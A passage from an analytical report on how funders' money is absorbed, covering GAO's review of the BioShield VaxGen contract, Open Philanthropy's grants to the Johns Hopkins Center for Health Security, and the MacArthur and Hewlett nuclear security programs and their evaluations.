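GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) blamed both HHS and VaxGen for the failure of the vaccine purchase contract. HHS signed the contract while the vaccine was at an early stage, before VaxGen had worked out how to keep it stable or make it in bulk. NIAID was already paying VaxGen to solve such problems, and the purchase contract interrupted that work several years before its planned end. HHS officials told GAO they had been 80% to 90% confident of success, but they had based this on their own impressions rather than an objective test of the product's maturity. Industry experts told GAO that even a large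 drug company could not have met the terms.

VaxGen signed the contract knowing that its chances of success were limited. It had no in-house experts on vaccine stability and formulation, and key staff left during the work. The rules also changed, and when the two sides signed, nobody knew what data the Food and Drug Administration would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine.

After its $878 million contract was cancelled, VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades that HHS required. The rest went back to the BioShield fund. Counting the full contract as spending in 2004 would have overstated the true figure by a factor of more than 400. The cancellation also explains much of BioShield's slow start. HHS committed 58% of the money available through fiscal 2008, and would have committed 83% if the VaxGen contract had survived.

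The government also budgeted $240 million through the National Institutes of Health to scale up production of this type of vaccine, and it lost two years on the VaxGen contract. In May 2007 HHS asked which companies might supply 25 million doses in VaxGen's place, but it had still not requested formal proposals when GAO reported in October.

HHS had stockpiled about 10 million doses of the anthrax vaccine BioThrax. More than $12 million worth had already expired, and GAO warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year. The Defense Department was vaccinating troops with the same vaccine and could have used the older doses first. Officials from the two departments discussed this in 2004, but the departments had separate budgets and used different legal powers to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, and they never set up a shared stock.

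### Lessons for small philanthropic fields

A funder of any size can run into BioShield's main difficulty. If it pays only for finished proposals from experienced teams, it will struggle to spend its money when few such teams exist. It may do better to move some of the money to training or early research, much as Congress moved BioShield money to BARDA.

The VaxGen case is also relevant to conditional grants, such as part of Resolution's award. Conditions can protect a funder's money if a plan fails, but they can't recover the lost time, and they may encourage a recipient to accept targets it doubts it can meet. VaxGen had few other sources of money, which is true of many small nonprofits.

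The microbiologists' complaint may apply even more strongly to small fields. A scientist who disliked NIAID's priorities could seek funding from other parts of the National Institutes of Health. Researchers on catastrophic biological risks have had far fewer alternatives, since one funder has supplied most of the private money, so they have more reason to choose subjects that this funder likes.

Poor coordination is easier to fix among foundations. One person can list every organization in a field of a few dozen, as several people have done for AI safety. Duplication among foundations also tends to do less harm, because a surplus policy institute wastes money without adding to the risk of an outbreak, as a surplus BSL-4 laboratory would.

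Other parts of the record are a poor guide to how quickly a field can absorb philanthropic money. The years Boston University waited for its laboratory don't indicate how long a think tank needs to hire ten analysts. Foundations can keep unspent money past the end of a fiscal year, so they have less reason than federal agencies to rush spending in September. A new funder probably couldn't match NIAID's speed in the first three years, because the institute began with program staff, expert reviewers and many university researchers who already knew how to apply. After the jump in funding, agencies and universities also had years of fairly steady budgets in which to catch up. Small fields can't count on that, especially when most of their money comes from one or two donors.

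## Large grants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and later biosecurity giving

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose analysts compiled the biodefense totals above, began in 1998 as a think tank on biological weapons and now works on epidemics of every kind. In January 2017 it received what was then Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant. It already had about 22 staff, a yearly budget of $5.3 million and a long record in the field, so its growth shows what an established institution can do with a large grant. The results may be quite different for a new one. The Center's growth is unusually easy to trace because it published staff lists and counts of its output until the COVID-19 pandemic.

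### The awards

Open Philanthropy's first award, in October 2016, went to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), a part-time fellowship that the Center had run since 2012. The $16 million grant followed three months later.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | ELBI | $2.74M | 3 years |
| January 2017 | General operating support and work on catastrophic risks | $16.00M | 3 years |
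| September 2019 | Biosecurity, catastrophic risks and ELBI | $20.19M | 3 years |
| September 2022 | Doctoral program, including scholarships | $3.91M | 3 years |
| 2023 | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics | $10.00M | 3 years |
| 2023–24 | Health Security Scholars, for early-career policy work (two awards) | $0.47M | Not stated |

These awards come to $53.3 million. The total leaves out an earlier grant for the doctoral program, which Open Philanthropy made in February 2020.

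The 2019 renewal raised the Center's support by only 8% over the two earlier awards, which together came to $18.74 million over three years. It was 26% larger than the $16 million grant alone, but it also paid for ELBI, which previously had its own grant. Part of the 8% increase came later. Good Ventures' *CHS* gives the original amount as $19.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* notes that the funder updated the figure in July 2022. The Center's *Annual Report 2019* (Miller, 2020) put the same grant at $19.1 million.

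Support then fell. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant of $10 million averages $3.3 million a year, half the rate of the 2019 grant. The doctoral award, which Good Ventures' *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* dates to September 2022, added about $1.3 million a year, mainly for students. Open Philanthropy's summary of the 2023 grant doesn't explain the reduction. Open Philanthropy may have thought less of the Center's plans, or expected the Center to raise more money elsewhere after the pandemic.

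### What the $16 million was for

Open Philanthropy said in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) that hardly anyone in biosecurity had recently worked on global catastrophic risks, and that few groups did policy research independently of government. It wanted to fill both gaps, and it considered the Center the leading American think tank in the field. The Center relied heavily on government grants and contracts, and its senior staff spent much of their time raising money and managing those contracts. Open Philanthropy hoped that flexible funding would let them choose more important projects and criticize policy more candidly.

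Open Philanthropy also had reservations about the Center's recent policy influence. It thought the Center had influenced policy strongly in the late 1990s and early 2000s but saw less evidence of influence in recent years, which it attributed to tight funding, dependence on government money and declining official interest in biosecurity. A grant could help with the first two problems but not the third. The Center also gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. It planned to devote about a third of its money and staff time to them, which Open Philanthropy thought reasonable because the systems that stop ordinary epidemics also help against the worst ones. Open Philanthropy added that some of this work might be controversial and that any large expansion is risky. It had not exhaustively reviewed the Center's publications or policy record.

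The grant had no fixed budget, but Open Philanthropy expected the Center to use it roughly as follows.

| Use | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Free existing staff from less important projects | $1.5M |
| Replace part of the unrestricted money from the Center's previous host | $1.3M |
| Hire new staff | $1.0M–1.3M |
| Pay direct project costs | $1.2M–1.5M |

The previous host was UPMC, a hospital and insurance group in Pittsburgh, which the Center had just left for Johns Hopkins.

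At $5.3 million a year, the grant was as large as the Center's existing budget. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise only to about $8 million, an increase of $2.7 million, because about half of the grant would replace the UPMC money and the contracts that staff would now turn down.

This made the grant much easier to absorb than its size suggests. The Center could spend about $2.8 million a year on existing staff without hiring anyone. Some of that money still changed what the staff did, since a researcher who gives up a minor contract can spend the time on catastrophic risks. Staff numbers alone don't show that change. The UPMC portion mostly prevented a loss, although without it the Center might have had to cut jobs.

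### Staff

The following numbers come from the Center's annual reports and exclude outside advisers, contributing scholars and student researchers. The 2019 figure includes one visiting scholar.

| | 2015–16 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and research staff | 13 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| Communications, finance, events and administration | 9 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 24 | 33 | 36 |

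The staff lists in the UPMC Center for Health Security's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) differ by two people in total. Ten new names appeared in 2018 and seven in 2019, while a few people left. Most of the growth therefore came in the second year of the grant. The lists don't give start dates, so some of that year's hires may have started only weeks into it.

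The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) gives a 26% increase in staff that year, and the next report gives 13%. Together these make 42% over two years, whereas the staff lists imply 50%. The Center may have counted part-time staff differently or counted on different dates.

If the budget did reach $8 million by 2018, money and staff both grew by about half, so the staff elasticity was close to 1. Each added employee cost about $245,000, compared with an earlier average of $241,000. Using the 2019 staff list raises the elasticity to 1.25, but by then the Center had gained other funders, so its budget may have exceeded $8 million. Neither estimate is precise, because $8 million was a forecast and the staff lists show headcount rather than full-time equivalents. The elasticity through 2018 would be only about 0.5 if the whole grant were treated as extra income,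 without subtracting income the Center lost or gave up.

The new posts broadly matched the plan. Open Philanthropy had expected the Center to hire researchers, a communications director, a grants manager and someone to run its website. The list included a director of communications by 2017, and a website designer and two budget specialists by 2018.

Several things probably made hiring easier. At least 16 of the 22 people on the 2015–16 list were still at the Center in 2019, including most of its senior researchers, so it had experienced people to supervise the newcomers. Many of the newcomers were analysts, who need less experience than senior scholars. The move to Johns Hopkins also gave the Center access to public health students. Of six student researchers it listed in 2018, one had become an analyst by the next year, another a research assistant and a third a visiting scholar. The move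 and the grant came at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

### The Emerging Leaders fellowship

ELBI was meant to increase the number of people with biosecurity expertise. Open Philanthropy predicted in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, its page on the October 2016 grant, that the small pool of experts would be "a rate-limiting factor in our efforts to grow this field". The fellowship takes about 28 people a year, including some who already work in biosecurity and others who have trained in a related subject and want to enter the field. Fellows attend workshops, meet senior experts and get to know people in other branches of the field.

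Open Philanthropy's ELBI grant mostly kept an existing program going. The Defense Department had funded the program's first five years and did not plan to renew its support, for reasons that Open Philanthropy understood to be unrelated to quality. The grant also added activities for former fellows. If the whole grant counts as replacing Defense Department money, replacement funding made up about 60% of the Center's first two awards.

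The grant paid for roughly 84 places over three years, or about $33,000 per place, including the activities for alumni. In 2017 the program had more than 120 applicants, more than four per place. The Center counted more than 100 alumni that year and more than 180 in 2019. These figures show that plenty of people wanted a part-time fellowship, but they don't show how many would have left their jobs to work full-time in biosecurity.

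The effect on careers is even harder to judge. The UPMC Center for Health Security said fellows had moved on to more responsible and influential positions. But people who win competitive fellowships often do well anyway, so a fair test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Open Philanthropy disclosed that its program officer, Jaime Yassif, had been a fellow in 2012. She knew the program well, but she was also more likely than an outsider to think highly of it.

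### Exercises, reports and publications

The Center's output grew less steadily than its staff.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles by staff | 36 | 29 | 43 |
| Articles per employee | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Expert interviews for research projects | 261 | 210 | 349 |
| Media mentions | 180+ | 370+ | 500+ |

The number of articles the Center published fell in 2018, when it added ten people, and then rose by almost half. New staff need time to produce publishable work, and journals need time to publish it, so a dip is unsurprising. It may also be chance, since a few delayed papers could account for it. Even in 2019, the Center published fewer articles per employee than in 2017. It had also begun to put more effort into large public exercises, which article counts don't measure.

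The rise in media coverage is partly due to a change in what the Center counted. In 2017 it counted news quotations of its staff, but from 2018 it also counted references to its work. Outbreaks of Ebola and measles also gave reporters more reasons to contact the Center. The number of projects is no better a measure. The Center listed 23 active projects in 2017 and 34 in 2018, but the 2018 figure includes projects that had not started. In 2019 it listed 21 active projects.

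The first big exercise was Clade X, on May 15, 2018. Former senior officials and one sitting member of Congress played American leaders during an outbreak of an engineered virus, which a fringe group had released to reduce the human population. In the scenario, 150 million people died within a year. The Center streamed the event live and later presented it to policymakers, including at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention.

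The Center then held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in New York on October 18, 2019. In the exercise, fifteen leaders from business, government and public health responded to a fictional new coronavirus that had spread from pigs to people. The scenario ended at 18 months, with 65 million deaths. Six days after the event, the Center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The average score was slightly over 40 out of 100, and the Index concluded that no country was fully prepared.

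The Center also did more of the work on catastrophic risks that its funder wanted. In 2017 it published a working definition of these risks, along with ten commentaries by other experts. A 2018 report argued that planners relied too much on lists of known pathogens and should pay more attention to respiratory RNA viruses, which include coronaviruses. In April 2019 another report singled out mRNA vaccines as promising. Both recommendations look good after COVID-19, which was caused by a respiratory RNA virus and against which mRNA vaccines became a main defense. But they could do little good unless somebody acted on them, and other scientists had already been working on both subjects for years.

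### Influence on policy

Some evidence suggests that officials listened to the Center. Tom Inglesby, its director, testified to Senate committees in 2018 and 2019. At a House hearing a month after Clade X, Representative Greg Walden cited the exercise as a reason to renew the main American law on pandemic preparedness. However, the law was about to expire, so Congress would have had to consider renewing it even if the exercise had not taken place. In October 2019 the World Health Organization made the Center one of its collaborating centers for health security.

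Event 201's hosts published seven recommendations on January 17, 2020, when the real coronavirus was already spreading, so there was little time to act on them. The recommendations included larger stockpiles of medical supplies and more capacity to make vaccines, which governments cannot build in a few weeks. Participants may have reacted faster because they had rehearsed, but the Center's annual report contains no evidence of that.

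Open Philanthropy had also hoped that the Center would speak more freely once it needed less government money. In February 2019 Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch publicly criticized the government for secretly approving experiments that could make dangerous viruses more transmissible. This fits that hope, but before the grant they had already co-written a critical article on such research in 2015 and a set of policy options in 2016.

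The Center also kept taking government money. It listed nine federal sponsors in 2017 and five in 2018, largely because the 2017 list named several offices within the same departments, while the 2018 list mostly gave the departments. If the offices are combined the same way as in the later list, the only federal sponsor missing in 2018 is the Food and Drug Administration. The lists don't give amounts, so the Center may still have reduced its government work.

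### How far the pandemic confuses the record

The pandemic had barely begun by the end of 2019, so it can't explain the growth in staff and output through that year. But it makes the years of the second large grant very hard to judge. From early 2020, governments and reporters wanted the Center's advice whatever Open Philanthropy did, and other donors had new reasons to pay for it.

*Emergency Response* (Gelfand, 2021), which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commissioned, begins its account of the pandemic work with senior scholar Caitlin Rivers on New Year's Day 2020. In its *Annual Reports*, the Center said that the response had required the intense focus of its entire team and that it had postponed its annual reports indefinitely. The yearly staff and output figures therefore stop just after the second grant began.

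A grant that had produced nothing measurable before 2020 might still have been valuable because it kept a trained team together for the emergency. The Center's directors made a similar argument in late 2020, writing that earlier work had prepared the staff to react quickly. This is plausible, since the Center had studied respiratory pandemics, mass vaccination and misinformation during outbreaks, and flexible money probably made it easier to drop other work in January 2020. But the claim comes from the institution that received the money, and there is no similar center without a grant to compare it with.

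Federal agencies also paid for related work after the emergency. Johns Hopkins Hub's *Johns Hopkins researchers play lead roles in epidemic preparedness project* (2023) reported that the CDC was funding the Center and other Hopkins groups to help communities prepare for new health threats. Open Philanthropy halved its support that same year. Public money may have filled some of the gap, though a grant for community preparedness can't simply replace unrestricted funding.

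### Biosecurity grants after 2024

Coefficient Giving made $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. The 2026 total so far is nearly three times the $53.3 million in listed awards to the Center since 2016.

The Center's record suggests that such growth will be difficult if most of the money must pay for policy researchers. Under the same three-year assumption as for the AI safety grants above, recipients of the 2024 to 2026 grants would spend about $82 million in 2026, enough for ten institutions with the $8 million budget Open Philanthropy expected the Center to have. At the Center's 2018 staffing level, those ten would need around 340 people, whereas the Center added 14 in about three years with an established name and a university behind it.

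Some biosecurity work, such as stockpiling protective equipment or testing far-UVC lamps, takes a lot of money relative to staff, so a small team may be able to use a very large grant. A few big awards could also account for much of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving says that most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks, a category that covers both AI and biosecurity, were made in 2026. The Center's 2019 award was slightly above $20 million.

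Coefficient Giving's announcement names several AI safety grantees and gives the size of their awards, but it names no biosecurity grantees. The totals are good evidence that the funder found and approved many more biosecurity proposals than before. They don't show whether the money went to older institutions, new organizations or equipment, or how fast the recipients have grown.

People still seem scarce. Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, which is almost exactly what it feared about biosecurity in 2016. ELBI and the doctoral grants may have helped without keeping up with the growth in funding, since the funder's biosecurity giving has more than doubled in each of the past two years while ELBI took about 28 fellows a year. Some fellows already worked in the field, so training them improved the workforce without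 enlarging it.

New organizations will probably find the money harder to absorb than the Center did. They have no lost income to replace and no existing staff to free from minor contracts, so nearly every dollar has to pay for something new. Even if they hire as quickly as the Center did, most of the people the 2026 grants pay for won't start until 2027 or 2028.

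## MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges program and what its evaluation found

The evaluation of the MacArthur Foundation's Nuclear Challenges program covers government actions in detail but has little on how grantees spent the money or whom they hired. The records of the Johns Hopkins Center, by contrast, cover staff and publications much more fully than policy. The MacArthur evaluation is therefore useful for separating grantees' output from changes in government policy. Grantees produced a great deal of research, unofficial diplomacy and training, but the United States left several of the agreements the program was meant to protect.

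The program's plan counted credible policy proposals and better-informed officials as "short-term outcomes". But a proposal is an output, and an informed official is at most a first step toward a new policy, so achieving both doesn't show that any government acted differently.

### The grants

ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the main evaluation of the program, counts 228 grants to 88 organizations between October 2014 and June 2020. They totaled $100.8 million, or about $17.5 million a year. The average grant was $442,000, and the average organization received about $200,000 a year, perhaps enough for one specialist and some expenses.

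Much of this money continued earlier support. MacArthur's board endorsed the program in December 2015, but the total includes grants that an older peace and security program had made for similar work. Many of the grantees had also received MacArthur money before. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* says the foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, or roughly $15 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes the program as a surge in funding, at around $20 million a year. Giving may have been lower just before the program began, but the increase over the long-run average was modest. The program is therefore better evidence of what an established field could do with steady support than of how a field handles rapid growth.

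MacArthur had been one of the three largest nuclear funders since 2012. It became the largest in 2016, and its share of all private nuclear funding grew. At least 17 funders gave $1 million or more a year between 2015 and 2018. Data on the other funders come from an index that relies on their own reports and omits anonymous gifts, so MacArthur's true share may have been somewhat smaller.

### The plan and the 2017 pivot

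MacArthur wanted every country to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium and to eliminate its stockpiles. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of these materials.

The program had two pathways toward this goal. One was to protect the "nuclear regime", the treaties, national policies and habits of cooperation through which countries manage nuclear risk. The other was to make the fuel cycle safer, meaning the production, storage and disposal of the materials. MacArthur reasoned that progress in some countries would make a global agreement more likely, and that a stable regime would give governments the chance to negotiate one. It hoped for a stable regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

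Grantees worked toward both milestones by developing policy proposals and taking them to officials, arranging talks between countries, and building the skills and workforce of the nuclear field. MacArthur spread the grants over five areas: the United States; Iran and North Korea; tensions between countries with and without nuclear weapons; allies that might reconsider their decision not to build nuclear weapons; and the global fuel cycle.

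ORS graded the change that each area could bring, using terms it credits to Liz Ruedy.

| Grade | Meaning | Where the program expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative | Things get worse more slowly | Relations with Russia; North Korea |
| Stabilizing | Things stop getting worse | Tensions between countries with and without nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Things start to improve | The U.S. Congress; the fuel cycle |

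Some areas had two grades. Work on Russia and North Korea, for example, could be either palliative or stabilizing.

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 made the regime pathway more urgent, because he had promised to break with existing nuclear agreements. In September 2017 MacArthur's board endorsed putting more money, and a larger share of the funding, toward protecting the regime. MacArthur also stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan. It did not significantly change the three approaches, the five areas or the expected outcomes.

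As a result, the grants did not match the milestones. ORS describes the extra money for the regime as buying largely palliative progress. But the milestones were a stable regime by 2025, which required the decline to stop, and an agreement by 2030, which required a large improvement. Meeting the 2025 date also depended on voters electing a supportive president in 2020, who would then need the whole term.

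### How the evaluators worked

ORS had been MacArthur's evaluation partner since November 2017 and collected the evidence for its report between May 2019 and June 2020. AI safety funders don't appear to have published a comparable evaluation of a whole program.

ORS completed 146 interviews, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches* (2021). Of these, 87 were with grantees, 14 with fellows whom the program had placed in Congress, 21 with American or European officials and 24 with outside experts. ORS also ran four focus groups, surveyed grantees, and read their reports and other publications.

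Two subcontractors studied Congress. Protagonist examined posts from more than 700 official Twitter accounts between 2016 and 2019 to see which members discussed nuclear issues and what positions they took. Foreign Policy for America scored members' votes and co-sponsorships across six Congresses. Twitter shows only what politicians choose to say in public, and the scorecard leaves out speeches and letters, but ORS could use them together to check grantees' accounts of their own influence.

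That check mattered because people with a stake in the program gave 101 of the 146 interviews. The officials weren't a neutral sample either, since ORS mostly approached those whom grantees had named. It interviewed no government representatives from outside the West, although much of the program concerned Russia, Iran and North Korea. MacArthur's staff reviewed the interview questions, advised on whom to interview and commented on early findings.

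Only 53 of 118 grantees answered the survey's questions about long-term goals, and only 30 of 65 answered those about the field's capacity. ORS also had no comparison group and acknowledged that it could hardly isolate the program's contribution from other influences on nuclear policy.

ORS judged one plan against the deadlines in that plan. In its summary of the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation warns that ORS did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be a misuse of the report.

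### What the money produced

Grantees wrote what ORS calls a reservoir of credible proposals on reducing arsenals, stopping the spread of weapons and managing dangerous materials. The proposals reached senior congressional staff and officials in several departments. Some officials told ORS the work was useful, for instance for following what other countries said at treaty meetings.

Grantees also kept people from rival countries talking. They organized "track 2" meetings between private experts and former officials, and "track 1.5" meetings, which serving officials also attend unofficially. A representative of U.S. Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, asked for one of the exchanges with Russia. Other meetings took place before the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, grantees worked to keep European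 governments committed to it. But official talks between the United States and Russia or North Korea did not become more productive.

The program paid for 18 year-long fellowships in Congress, divided between the two parties. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. It is difficult to tell how much the fellowships contributed to this, because senators who already cared about nuclear policy may have been more willing to take a fellow. ORS said of similar activity in the House that members might have acted the same way without a fellow.

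The number of members who frequently posted about nuclear issues also rose, from 17 in 2016 to 27 in 2019. Most took positions that ORS did not count as supporting the regime. Grantees could raise interest in the subject without winning votes, and ORS found no sign that the two parties had moved closer.

The best evidence of outcomes comes from the fuel cycle, where ORS describes four cases in three countries.

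| Case | What happened | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|
| American plutonium plant | The government closed a South Carolina project to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel in 2018 | The United States still had to dispose of the plutonium |
| American submarine fuel | Congress funded research on low-enriched uranium, at $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019 | The Navy still used highly enriched uranium |
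| Japanese plutonium | Japan acknowledged in 2018 that it needed to reduce its stockpile | Japan still planned to extract more plutonium from used fuel |
| Finnish nuclear waste | The regulator and a grantee developed a blockchain record for checking buried waste | The method was still in a pilot |

Grantees probably contributed to all four. Congressional staff confirmed the grantees' influence on the submarine money in interviews, and former American officials confirmed it for Japan. But there were other pressures too. By 2014 the projected cost of completing the South Carolina plant had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which gave Congress a strong reason to stop it regardless of nuclear security. The government later planned to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site. ORS chose these four as some of its clearest examples, so they don't show how often grantees' work changed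 policy.

### Why ORS saw no line of sight

ORS used "line of sight" to mean evidence that progress so far made the later goals clearly likely. It checked each step of the plan, in which grants would lead to proposals and dialogue, then to a stable regime, and finally to an agreement on nuclear materials. It found that the grants had led to proposals and dialogue, but could not find good evidence for the later steps.

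Two of MacArthur's four measures of a stable regime were the number of countries with nuclear weapons and the number of nuclear weapons in the world. Neither had changed significantly, and ORS found no connection between the grants and these results. It also noted that the United States and Russia were improving their weapons, which the number of weapons doesn't reflect.

The other two measures, the survival of treaties and officials' confidence in the regime, had worsened. Besides leaving the JCPOA, the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a class of missiles, and decided to leave the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was at risk when ORS finished its evaluation. ORS considered the regime much weaker than when the program began.

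Prospects for an agreement on nuclear materials were no better. Grantees had helped draft and promote a treaty to ban further production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons, and in 2018 they advised a United Nations group preparing for possible talks, but governments never began formal negotiations. ORS saw no other forum that could produce such an agreement.

Global stockpiles of highly enriched uranium and plutonium hardly changed between 2015 and 2019. ORS estimated that uranium fell from 1,370 metric tons to 1,315, while plutonium rose from 505 to 520. Neither change exceeds the margin of error in the latest estimate. ORS attributed the fall in uranium mainly to American and Russian disposal of surplus material and found no evidence that the grants affected global totals.

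### Could the field use the money?

One explanation for the result is that nuclear organizations could not use $100 million well. That is true only if they left the money idle or did poor work with it, and if more capable organizations would have come closer to the goals.

The amount of research and the number of meetings make it unlikely that many grantees were idle. ORS did not report how quickly grantees spent their awards, how many people they hired or what each project cost, so there may still have been delays or waste. But spending most of the money probably didn't require rapid hiring, since many grantees were familiar organizations and the average award was small.

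There is better evidence that grantees could have used the money more effectively. Some officials thought grantees misunderstood what drives members of Congress or delivered advice at the wrong time. Grantees pursued many different goals and rarely coordinated closely. In Ploughshares' *Evolving the Field* (2022), a survey of people who work on nuclear policy, 35% to 40% of respondents named fragmentation and competition as a critical challenge, and two-thirds named dwindling funding. The problems are related, because organizations that compete for the same few funders may fear that cooperation will cost them a grant.

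MacArthur was partly responsible for the lack of coordination. Several grantees told ORS that they had not clearly understood the program's goals or approaches when they received their grants. MacArthur explained the plan at meetings in September and October 2019, almost four years after the board had endorsed it. ORS also questioned how widely the grants were spread and had trouble seeing how those in some areas could contribute to a common result.

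The program's work on capacity had a similar weakness, because "capacity" meant several quite different things. MacArthur paid for communications training and gave some flexible grants so that organizations could respond to events. It also wanted to encourage alternatives to deterrence, the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. Another aim was to attract younger and more diverse experts, who ORS found were hard to recruit into a field dominated by white men. ORS advised MacArthur to work out which kind of capacity grantees most needed to achieve its goals.

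Even so, ORS doubted that greater capacity would have been enough. Grantees did well when a government was already considering a decision on nuclear materials, but they could rarely put an issue on the agenda or keep an opportunity open. In Iran and North Korea, ORS thought that even organizations with enough expertise and flexibility would have had few opportunities to act. Poor coordination may have prevented some smaller successes, but it is unlikely to explain the collapse of treaties that presidents control.

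### Did politics close the way?

In *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, an essay from the start of Joe Biden's presidency, MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater argued that the program could succeed only under the right political conditions and that Trump's actions had made it impossible to reduce nuclear risk. This explanation is convenient for a foundation because it blames neither the grantees nor the people who chose them, but it is well supported for the regime pathway. The White House made the decisions on the main treaties and was skeptical of them, and grantees had little access to its top officials. The Stanley Center likewise described arms control between the United States and Russia as at a standstill.

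Some progress was still possible while Trump was president. The South Carolina plant shut, Japan changed its stated policy, and Congress doubled funding for submarine fuel research. These decisions depended on a department, a committee or an allied government, and none required Russia's consent. A hostile president seems to have blocked treaties much more than work on nuclear materials in particular countries.

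Better politics probably would not have been enough either. Campaigners had wanted a ban on producing these materials long before Trump took office, but disputes between countries with and without nuclear weapons stood in the way, and a new American president could not settle those alone. ORS warned that Biden's election would not repair relations with Russia or undo the treaty withdrawals. Chang and her colleagues agreed that his victory probably came too late for the program's deadlines.

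Grantees could also have tried to change the politics by involving the public. MacArthur had decided against public campaigns because they would be costly and might not work, and concentrated on persuading officials. Some people ORS interviewed thought pressure from voters could help, particularly in districts with nuclear facilities. The program never tested this, so its record doesn't show whether public pressure could have changed the politics where private advice had not.

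If politics was the main obstacle, slowing the damage may have been the most useful thing grantees could do. One grantee told ORS that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death". An extra year of Iran keeping to some limits could be worth far more than the grants that helped secure it, but ORS had no way to measure how much time grantees had gained. Measuring progress toward a stable regime captures little of the value of such work, even when it succeeds.

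### Was the goal wrong for the period?

The last explanation is that MacArthur chose a goal that private grants could not advance in these years, when it could have foreseen this and chosen a more achievable one.

The goal was ambitious in 2015, but there was some basis for it. Governments had held Nuclear Security Summits since 2010, many countries had reduced or removed their weapons-usable material, and Iran had just accepted limits on its program. A funder could reasonably have expected some of that progress to continue, though ending stockpiles worldwide would still have required Russia, China and every other nuclear power to agree.

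By September 2017 the case was much weaker. MacArthur had seen enough danger to redirect its money, but it kept the same goal. ORS found that the plan did not say what would count as a sufficiently stable regime, or how much decline would require a different approach. MacArthur might have avoided this by setting separate goals for work to limit the damage, such as preserving a given agreement or line of communication through 2020.

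The grants did not fit the long-term goal closely either. ORS noted that work toward a negotiated agreement on materials had not been a main focus of funding, and only a few grantees pursued it. This makes it harder to blame the program's failure on the goal alone, although a program that put most of its money into the agreement might also have failed.

The four fuel-cycle cases suggest that smaller national goals would have been more achievable. They would also have suited the grantees better, since many knew the responsible officials and had studied the issues for years. But meeting those goals might not have accomplished much. ORS could not say how closing a plant in South Carolina or changing a policy in Japan would lead to a global agreement, and the United States and Russia would still have held most of the world's material. MacArthur left the field after a final round of grants worth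 about $30 million, so it never tried the smaller goals at the same scale.

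## What happened to nuclear organizations when large funders left

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, another large foundation, left nuclear security before MacArthur did. It left in 2014, after seven years of grants that people in the field had welcomed. Both exits tested how much the field depended on large funders. An organization depends on a funder if it would have to cut staff or work when the grants stopped. This is more likely when the funder provides much of its income and no one else will pay for the same work.

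### Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative

Hewlett began its Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008, when disarmament had unusual political support. The year before, four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama soon made it a priority. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), the final evaluation, counts 128 grants worth $24.7 million, or about $3.5 million a year. Five organizations received 53% of the money. They included the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ($4.5 million), the Ploughshares Fund ($3.3 million) and Stanford University ($3 million).

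The people ORS interviewed credited Hewlett with teaching the nuclear field, which mostly wrote reports, to run campaigns. Its grants allowed Ploughshares to coordinate the campaign for New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. Hewlett also gave general operating support, which was rare among nuclear funders. One grantee used it to employ a half-time communications specialist, who recruited other organizations to the campaign.

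Hewlett had always meant the initiative to be temporary, but it set no end date at the start, and some grantees and fellow funders did not realize it would end. Other funders found the exit abrupt and felt blindsided, because Hewlett had worked openly with them for years and then left them out of the decision. Hewlett increased its grants for strengthening organizations in the final year. But ORS could not tell who would now bring funders and grantees together, or who would support the work in Turkey and Brazil, where the field had been tiny or nonexistent before Hewlett became a main funder.

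ORS reported in March 2015, when it was too soon to know which of these efforts would survive. MacArthur's larger nuclear program was just starting, which may have softened the loss but also made the field more reliant on MacArthur.

Dependence also made it harder for Hewlett to learn how its grants were doing. Program officers judged that over 80% of the grants had met their targets. ORS doubted that grantees' reports were always candid, because an organization that admitted failure could lose its next grant.

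### Why MacArthur left

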